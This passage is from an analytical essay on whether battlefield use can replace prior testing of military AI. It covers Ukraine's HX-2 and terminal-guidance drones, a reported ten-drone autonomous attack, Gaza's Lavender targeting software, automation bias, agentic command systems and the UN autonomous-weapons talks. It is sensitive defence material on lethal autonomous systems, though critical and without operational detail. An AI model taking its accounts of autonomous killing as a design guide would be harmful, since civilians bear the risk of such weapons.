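The HX-2's software can find a target by itself, and the pilot confirms it before the drone attacks. But the crew's commander said the software couldn't detect whether a target had already been destroyed. Helsing told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front "to allow a fundamental assessment" of their wartime performance. That is a fair reason not to judge the drone by one afternoon's poor results, but it also means that Germany was paying for thousands of them before their manufacturer considered such an assessment possible. A sergeant in the unit said that Helsing's earlier model, the HF-1, had also started badly but went on to hit more than half its targets in the area after the company responded to complaints.

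These cases support the claim that the front exposes weaknesses that trials elsewhere miss. The documented failures mostly involved radio links, motors and navigation. They wasted drones and endangered crews, but none of these accounts describes a drone attacking the wrong people. A trial can also be realistic without taking place in battle. In 2024 the American company Shield AI brought its V-BAT reconnaissance drone to a Ukrainian test range, where seven powerful jammers worked against it at once. Ukrainian forces flew it over contested territory only after it passed, and there it located a Russian air-defence battery for a rocket strike.

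### New versions and combat footage

Oleksii Vyskub, Ukraine's first deputy defence minister, says manufacturers often update their drones every three months and send them back into combat. He could name only one Western company ready to keep that pace. Software can change faster. When a new kind of drone or missile appears, the team behind Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that detects aircraft by sound, needs about a week to gather enough recordings. It then retrains its model and updates the sensors remotely. Developers of recognition software also have reason to update their models quickly, because a model trained on plain green trucks may fail on striped ones.

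The ministry lets Ukrainian companies train AI models on combat footage through Avengers Labs, a platform built around 5 million labelled video frames that show tanks, artillery, infantry and aircraft. More than 100 companies also use Brave1's Dataroom, which focuses on aerial targets such as the long-range Shahed drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. Developers train their models inside these protected environments, so the army doesn't have to hand over the footage.

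The footage can also be used for testing. According to CSIS, the Avengers team keeps a separate set of images that it never uses for training. The set includes tanks in different colours, in bushes, under camouflage and behind anti-drone nets, and the team uses it to measure how often a model raises a false alarm. Repeating this test after each update is a low-effort version of the retesting that learning systems need, but it checks only the recognition step, and only in situations that somebody thought to include.

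The ministry says that Avengers Labs detects 70 percent of the enemy equipment visible in the army's live video feeds. It does not say how many of the detections are wrong, for example because the system mistook a civilian car for a military vehicle. Developers evidently can measure this kind of error, since CSIS gives a false-positive rate of 1.6 percent for Zvook.

Footage from the front is probably also incomplete. In 2024 a manager at NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company that sells terminal-guidance software, told Reuters that jamming around valuable targets meant the company could not always confirm strikes visually, The Christian Science Monitor reported. Developers are least likely to see the attacks in which terminal guidance matters most, because those are the ones in which the drone's link fails. Unless another drone films the attack, they may not learn whether the drone hit its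 target, missed it or hit something else.

### Ten drones without a link

In June 2026, New Scientist reported on an experiment in which nobody was meant to see the drones' video feed, citing Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone manufacturer. He said at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy that the Ukrainian military had sent ten quadcopters towards Russian positions near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years earlier. According to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*, the drones were programmed to cover 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes and then switch to "Terminator mode", in which the software searched for targets and attacked them.

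The drones operated with no video and no control link. *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." Afterwards, pilots flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

If this is accurate, the ten quadcopters were autonomous weapons in the strict sense, and they killed people. But the account comes only from Kokhanovskyy, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it. He also has a commercial interest in the subject. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), he wants Ukraine to relax its rules on autonomy and is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that need a person only at the last step. That doesn't make the account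 false, and if he had invented it, he might have claimed more than two soldiers and a truck.

Taken at face value, the experiment showed little more than that such drones can reach an area without a link and hit something there. If each drone hit one thing, the two soldiers and the truck account for at most three of the ten drones. The other seven may have crashed, missed, found nothing, or hit something that the later flights did not spot. Nobody saw what any drone selected or passed over. The later flights could hardly establish whether the soldiers were already wounded or trying to surrender when the drones struck.

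Even a perfect result would have proved little with so few drones. Suppose that observers had watched all ten attack a lawful target. A system that picks the wrong target a quarter of the time would still produce such a clean run in about one try out of eighteen:

0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056

Kokhanovskyy's description suggests that the planners relied on the choice of area to protect civilians. A drone that kills everything it sees does not need to distinguish soldiers from civilians if no civilians are there. That may have been a reasonable assumption on that stretch of front in 2024, but if the drones' safety depended on it, the experiment cannot support using them elsewhere.

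It is also unclear why the project stopped. Kokhanovskyy blames existing restrictions. One academic quoted in Tom's Hardware inferred instead that the attack must have shown drones are more effective with people in the loop. Without a record of the ten flights, outsiders cannot tell whether restrictions or poor performance ended the project.

### What Ukraine says its rules are

The defence ministry consistently says that a human operator makes the final decision on which target to select and attack, and that it follows ethical principles for AI in defence. The military maintains that it complies with international humanitarian law. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, an August 2026 article from the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that the ministry's current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets in the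 final stage.

The reports disagree about what is forbidden. dev.ua reports that the ban covers AI in the final stage of attacks on enemy soldiers. Small Wars Journal describes a ban on AI in the final stage of interception, which, read literally, would outlaw the terminal guidance that the ministry wants on every drone. UNITED24 Media reports that software may steer the drone but a person must approve what it hits, which fits the ministry's own statements best. Officials at the embassy event indicated that the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies, so the rule may change.

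The same UNITED24 Media article says that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons. Both statements can be true, because a ministry can forbid something without having defined it, decided how to test it or named who may grant exceptions. CSIS found that Ukraine had no formal definition of an autonomous weapon and that Ukrainians often used "autonomous" to mean "unmanned". The country also lacks a long-term strategy for military AI, which CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* attributes mainly to the government's limited management capacity and political leaders' inexperience.

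The most detailed guidance for Ukrainian troops comes from Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation. Its 2026 booklet, *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts*, recommends that every autonomous system undergo technical certification and a legal weapons review before combat, and that it return to base, shut down or disable itself if it loses contact. The ten quadcopters, which flew before the booklet appeared, were designed to keep operating after losing contact. Geneva Call's *Resources* page classifies the booklet as training material, and the recommendations do not bind the army.

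Ukrainian officials justify the pace as necessary for survival. Russia has far more soldiers, and the Ukrainian military told CSIS that it wants machines to replace people in direct combat because it cannot sustain the losses. In a submission to the United Nations on military AI, Ukraine said it develops the technology only for self-defence. It also listed risks, including the "hasty integration of underdeveloped AI into weapons systems", which it said could increase civilian casualties, especially if the AI is bad at identifying targets.

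## Can use in war stand in for testing beforehand?

Ukraine has warned the United Nations about rushing AI into weapons, yet its own manufacturers send new versions to the front every few months. People who defend this practice argue that in a fast-moving war, an army can test properly only at the front. They rarely deny that testing matters.

### The case for learning in combat

No test range can fully reproduce an enemy who is trying to defeat the weapon. Testers can use jammers and decoys, but they can only copy tricks they already know. Russian units change their jamming and camouflage within weeks, so after a year of trials, testers might approve a drone for conditions that no longer exist. Even Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who want tighter regulation of military AI, list gaps between exercise and combat performance among the technology's risks.

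Delay also costs lives. If terminal guidance raises a drone's success rate from about 15 to 75 percent, the middle of CSIS's ranges, the average number of launches a crew needs falls sharply:

1 / 0.15 ≈ 6.7 launches per success without guidance

1 / 0.75 ≈ 1.3 launches per success with it

Every extra launch keeps the crew within reach of Russian fire and lets the target keep shooting. Six more months of trials would mean six more months of those extra launches. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, doubts Ukraine's safeguards but told UNITED24 Media, "When facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible."

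Defenders also argue that without the software, the army would keep fighting with less precise methods. Gunners would fire unguided shells, which at long range can land a hundred metres or more from the target, and tired analysts would pick targets from incomplete intelligence. If the new system harms fewer civilians than these methods, defenders say, withholding it until it passes a demanding test does not protect civilians.

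### The case against

When an army first relies on untested software, nobody knows how often it is wrong. International humanitarian law requires commanders to take feasible precautions and to call off attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm. A commander who doesn't know how often the software mistakes civilians for fighters cannot estimate that harm properly.

The people at risk also haven't agreed to take part. Khlaaf and West draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that engineers should calculate a risk and that a democratic society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people. Civilians in a war zone have no say in how much risk to accept from targeting software. They don't consent to being bombed with thoroughly tested weapons either,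 but the objection is stronger when an army could have found a fault beforehand and civilians die because it didn't look.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that governments unsure how well their AI weapons work may seek out conflicts in which to test them. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that the Gospel and Lavender have set a precedent for error-prone targeting, and that armies may now extend that precedent to foundation models, the general-purpose AI behind chatbots. A system's continued use can come to look like proof that it works.

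### What combat data measures

A proper trial starts with a question, such as how often a drone attacks a civilian vehicle when military and civilian traffic share a road. The testers decide beforehand how many runs to make, so they cannot stop after a lucky streak. They count every attempt and every wrong target, and someone with no stake in the result judges it.

Combat feedback usually shows only whether the drone hit something, which is easier to establish than what prior testing would measure. Failed launches may go uncounted, and the manufacturer often helps interpret the results. Because there is no agreed point at which to stop collecting results, a company can quote figures from its product's best month.

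Wrongful deaths are particularly easy to miss. Drone footage may show a burning van without showing who was driving it. If the army judges a strike by the same intelligence it used to select the target, it may record a dead civilian as a dead militant. Developers who train the next version of the software on that record will teach it to repeat the mistake.

Noah Sylvia wrote in a 2024 RUSI commentary on Gaza that there was no indication that Israel's military was trying to learn from its strikes. He thought it was fairly easy to check who had died, given journalists' reports, Gaza health ministry records and Israel's constant surveillance. The military has since denied ignoring the results of its strikes.

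Combat's great advantage is volume. Suppose testers want to be 95 percent confident that a drone chooses the wrong target less than 1 percent of the time. They would need about 300 engagements without a single wrong choice, because a drone with a 1 percent error rate would still manage such a run about one time in twenty:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A large war can provide 300 real attacks within days, a number that most test ranges cannot stage realistically. But an attack adds to the evidence only if someone establishes what the drone hit.

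An army can also test targeting software on a war's data without using the software to attack. It can run new recognition software on live drone video while crews choose the targets, then compare the software's choices with what the crews and later checks found. The software would face real camouflage and traffic, but its mistakes would hurt nobody. The same method works for a program that proposes people or buildings as targets. It is less useful for terminal guidance, which must be tested in flight against jamming, though a crew can do this by aiming at wrecks on empty ground.

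For decision-support systems, this considerably weakens the defenders' argument. The need for realistic conditions is a good reason to test in a war zone, but it does not by itself justify acting on the results before anyone has checked them.

### Compared with what?

Defenders of these systems compare them with existing methods, which is reasonable only if someone actually tests the two against each other. A test could give analysts and software the same cases, or compare guided and unguided attacks in similar places. Either way, it would need to count wrong targets as well as hits. Neither Israel nor Ukraine has published such a comparison. CSIS's figures for terminal guidance come closest, but they measure success against intended targets, not harm to other people.

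Khlaaf and West reject average human performance as a safety standard. They argue that AI fails differently and less predictably than people, and that safety depends on the harm a system causes while doing its job, whether or not a person could do that job. They point to self-driving cars, where researchers have criticised companies for using misleading human-performance figures to excuse unreliable software.

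The argument that software and people fail differently is persuasive. A program with a bad rule about phones will apply it to everyone whose phone fits the pattern, while an exhausted analyst's mistakes may be unrelated to each other. But a commander has to choose among the methods available, and software that falls short of an ideal standard may still be safer than artillery. A sensible test would set a maximum error rate and also compare the software with whatever the army would otherwise do.

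The comparison also has to cover the whole campaign, because software changes how many attacks an army can make. Suppose that analysts propose 100 targets in a month and get 10 percent wrong, while software proposes 1,000 and gets only 5 percent wrong:

analysts: 100 × 0.10 = 10 mistaken targets

software: 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 mistaken targets

The software is twice as accurate but produces five times as many mistakes because the army carries out more attacks. An army could defend the extra attacks as militarily necessary, but it could not claim that the lower error rate made civilians safer.

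### Whether human approval makes up for weak testing

Israel and Ukraine both say that people, not software, decide what to attack. If those people reliably caught the software's errors, its accuracy would matter less. Research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly, gives reason to doubt that they do.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave participants a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, its users missed it more often than people working without the aid. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice even though other instruments they knew to be fully reliable contradicted it.

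In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how people use AI advice in a military setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, then offered them advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to over-reliance, which levelled off among people who knew more. Training might therefore help, although a survey of the public is a poor substitute for testing officers under fire.

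Pressure at work can strengthen the bias. Sylvia thought the hurried reviews reported in Gaza probably reflected fatigue and demands for more targets as well as trust in the machine. Hoskins told UNITED24 Media that operators are under constant pressure to defer to AI, and called the human-in-the-loop argument "nonsensical". He gave a hypothetical scenario rather than data, and his conclusion is too sweeping. A pilot who picks out a tank on the screen before switching on terminal guidance has made a real choice, although an officer who has 20 seconds to approve a name has much less chance to find a mistake, especially without the underlying intelligence.

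Armies could test how well human reviewers catch bad targets by slipping known wrong ones into a practice queue, having ordinary officers review it at wartime speed, and counting how many they reject. Neither the Ukrainian nor the Israeli military has published results from such an exercise. Without them, it is unclear how many of the software's errors human approval prevents, and the software's accuracy is also unknown.

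### The place and the people in it

The risk from an untested drone can range from modest to serious depending on where it is used. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticism of one military AI system may not apply to another, and that the context and limits of use usually matter more than the system itself.

Most civilians have left the areas along much of Ukraine's front line, so a drone whose recognition software mistakes one kind of vehicle for another will often still hit something military. In Gaza, suspected militants lived among some two million people, so even a low error rate could put many civilians on a target list. Not knowing the software's accuracy was therefore more dangerous in Gaza, even though the software there only advised people.

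The contrast doesn't apply to all of Ukraine's war. Its newer drones fly far behind Russian lines, where supply trucks share roads with Ukrainian civilians living under occupation. A record from trenches empty of civilians is little evidence of how drones perform there. It would be even weaker evidence of how a product advertised as tested in Ukraine would perform in a foreign army's war in another climate.

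The two wars also differ in consent. Ukraine's government mostly takes these risks on its own territory, and its own citizens are among those who would suffer from a mistake or a Russian breakthrough. Palestinians in Gaza had no say in the Israeli government's decisions and were not protected by its weapons. Israel also describes its war as self-defence, so necessity alone does not distinguish the two cases. Ukraine has a stronger claim to experiment near the front because the people who bear the risk also stand to benefit, but this does not justify skipping tests that it could run on stored footage.

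### Faulty software or permissive policy?

One objection to calling Gaza a laboratory is that the word blames software for what commanders chose to do. A perfectly accurate list of militants tells an army whom it may attack, but not how many bystanders it should be willing to kill. Suppose that every one of 1,000 strikes hits a correctly identified militant, and that each kills five civilians on average. Now suppose that another army works from a list that is only 90 percent accurate but attacks away from homes, so that bystander deaths average one for every two strikes:

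perfect list, permissive policy: 1,000 × 5 = 5,000 civilian deaths

flawed list, stricter policy: 100 + (1,000 × 0.5) = 600 civilian deaths

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why better testing could not have settled the worst allegations about Gaza. If the reported limits on civilian deaths are accurate, most of the harm they allowed could have happened even if Lavender had made no mistakes.

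Sylvia reaches a similar conclusion in RUSI's commentary. He writes that failures of accuracy or discrimination "must be blamed solely on human choices". He also distinguishes a precise weapon from a discriminate strike, since a guided bomb can land exactly where it was aimed and still kill everyone in the building. In his view, Israel used AI to expand and speed up its targeting, when the same technology could ideally have helped planners compare the civilian harm from different munitions and strike locations.

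But the emphasis on speed also shows where the objection fails, because commanders can apply a permissive limit only as often as they have targets. Under a bad policy, a staff that finds one junior militant a week will do limited damage, but software that supplies hundreds lets the army apply the policy hundreds of times. And if Abraham's sources are right, the army relaxed human scrutiny because of the sample check of Lavender. Commanders were responsible for that decision, but they based it on a belief about the software's accuracy. The word "laboratory" is misleading if it suggests that a better algorithm would have made the campaign humane, but it is fair as a criticism of commanders who let an accuracy estimate replace human scrutiny.

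### Ways of closing the gap

Most proposals try to let armies learn from use in war while still testing a system before its first attack. With staged fielding, an army would first run the software alongside its existing process without using the output. It might next allow attacks on armoured vehicles in an area without civilians, and widen the area or the types of target only if the system's record justified it. These limits would also keep the conditions of use close to those in which testers had tried the weapon.

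The record would have to cover every engagement, including aborted attacks and those with unknown outcomes. Testers would also repeat earlier trials after each update, which for recognition software could mean running it overnight on stored images. Independent review takes longer, but it does not require a large peacetime agency. A military team that neither developed the product nor gets credit for its hits could examine the record.

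AI agents make testing harder. An agent is software that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing for itself which information and tools to use. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, in which agents are meant to scan intelligence continuously and give commanders options. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that agents weaken eight assumptions behind the usual methods.

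One assumption is that the system in service is the one that the testers examined. An agent with a memory changes as it works, even when nobody updates it. Another is that separately tested parts will behave as expected together, although several agents can combine reasonable individual outputs into a bad plan. Errors can also build up along a chain of steps. If each of 20 steps has a 98 percent chance of being right, and nothing corrects a mistake along the way, the whole chain is right only about two-thirds of the time:

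0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

Richard and colleagues conclude that an agent can meet every formal testing requirement without producing enough evidence of how it will behave in service. They think developers can still support narrower claims, such as that an agent will stay within a defined mission. They accept that some evidence can come only from actual service, which partly supports the defenders of wartime learning. But they want that evidence to come from monitored, staged use, with approvals that expire and a named person or body responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Their review excludes simpler machine-learning systems, so its warning applies to what armies are buying now, not to Lavender or Ukraine's terminal guidance.

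### The Red Cross and the UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December draft by the convention's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems, calls on states to conduct "testing and evaluation, including realistic simulations", and to review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon finds and attacks targets. It also calls on states to limit the area, duration, types of target and number of attacks, and to take steps against automation bias.

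The testing clause uses "should", not "must", and sets no pass mark. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the group in March, asked for changes that would turn this part of the draft into legal requirements.

The draft covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention. It therefore excludes decision-support systems such as Lavender and the Gospel, however little time officers spend on a target. It would cover Ukraine's reported ten-drone attack, but not ordinary terminal guidance, because a person has already selected the target.

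The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said the agreed definition depends on what a weapon "is capable of", not on its intended purpose. Read literally, the definition could cover a drone that can choose and attack targets on its own, even if its crew approves every strike. It still excludes software that cannot attack anything.

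In den Bosch later told diplomats that the report contained a broad range of measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. His summary did not mention testing by name. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and that important paragraphs were missing. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide how to exercise human control. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch called the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty but thought it understated states' progress.

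The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, recommended stricter limits in a working paper for the final session (ICRC, 2026). It would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and allow the rest to attack only "military objectives by nature". These are things that are military in themselves, such as tanks, rather than a house or civilian van that fighters are using.

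These limits would make testing easier. Testers can measure how well software recognises a tank, but it is much harder to show that a drone can tell a fighter from a civilian or notice that a soldier is surrendering. The limits could hamper Ukraine considerably, since its autonomous drones could no longer hunt infantry or the civilian vehicles that Russian troops use for supplies.

On November 21, 2026, the convention's member states agreed to further talks to develop rules within two years. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that about 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules on a short timetable. The United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, and the decision left open whether the rules will be binding. All 128 member states must agree on the result, so any one of them can block it. Some observers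 and former military officials say governments should be ready to negotiate outside the convention instead.
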